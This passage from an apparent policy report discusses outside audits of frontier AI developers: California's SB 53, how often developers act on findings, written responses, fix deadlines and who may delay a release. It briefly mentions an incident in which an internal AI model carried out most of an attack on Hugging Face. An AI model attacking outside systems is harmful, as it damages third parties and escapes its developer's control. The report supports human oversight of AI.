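California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that none were involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its response to both the California law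 and the European code.

In the rest of the United States, companies have mostly made voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says its November assessments fulfill commitments under the White House Accord, and observes that nobody was forcing the company to do the assessments. If so, an evaluator who thinks the access is too narrow can complain in public but has no authority to appeal to. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it does not oblige any company to admit an auditor.

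Even a modest legal rule could help with the problem that Gujarat solved. A law could have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, while letting the developer veto that choice for stated security reasons, or it could require a developer to publish its reasons for refusing access. Neither rule needs a regulator with much technical expertise, which OpenAI has argued the US government currently lacks.

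### Follow-up

Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. In the example at the start of this report, auditors noticed 21 of 100 serious flaws, and 19 of those were reported and acted on, which is a generous assumption. If auditors report 90 percent of the flaws they notice, the developer tries to fix 70 percent of those, and 80 percent of the fixes work, then only about 11 of the 21 flaws are fixed.

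#### How often do developers act?

OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models, but no developer appears to publish the share of outside findings it has acted on. Individual cases are encouraging. For example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But companies have more reason to publicise the findings they fixed than those they ignored.

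METR listed its objections both before and after Anthropic responded in its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. By a rough count, significant objections fell by about a third, from 19 to 13 in total, and minor ones by about two fifths, from 36 to 21. METR dropped some objections because Anthropic revised its report, but others because Anthropic gave it reassuring information or because METR expected a correction. Anthropic's revisions were to documents, which are much easier to change than a model's training.

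Government auditing has better records. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks what happens to its recommendations, and agencies have typically carried out about three quarters of them within four years. The agencies are under some pressure to act, since the law requires them to tell Congress in writing what they are doing about each report. Four years is also far too long for AI, since ChatGPT had only just been released four years before December 2026.

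#### Written responses and deadlines

A developer should answer each substantive finding in writing. It can accept the finding and name a person and a date for the fix, or reject it and explain why. A rejection can be reasonable, because auditors make mistakes, but putting it in writing lets others judge the explanation later. After the Hugging Face incident, readers couldn't tell which findings OpenAI had accepted.

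The deadline should depend on the flaw. A developer may be able to fix a hole in its monitoring software within days, while correcting a tendency that arose in training could take months. During those months, the developer can still restrict what the model is allowed to do. The auditors and the developer should agree on these deadlines before the audit, when neither knows whose reputation the findings could damage.

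The auditors who found a flaw should also retest the fix, and their contract should include paid or reserved time for this. Otherwise they will probably have moved on to another project, and the developer will check its own fix. Apollo's plan to publish two reports could help, because Apollo can use the second to describe what OpenAI did about the first.

Publication puts pressure on developers even when no contract does. NPR mentions a recent outside report on how much Anthropic's use of AI has sped up its development of new models. The report led to calls for regulation, which a private memo with the same contents could not have done.

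#### Who may delay a release?

At present the developer usually decides whether to act on an audit's findings. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay OpenAI's releases and will decide for itself whether to act on them.

If auditors had a veto over deployment, developers couldn't ignore their findings, but the auditors' mistakes would also be more damaging. Apollo recommended against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and is still unsure whether that was too cautious. A veto would also give developers that choose their own auditors a strong reason to choose lenient ones. It would be safer to introduce a veto only after someone other than the developer chooses the auditors.

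A more modest rule would require the developer to answer every serious finding in writing, and show its board the answers, before release. This would delay a careful company by a few days. The rule would also have to cover internal use, because the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release.
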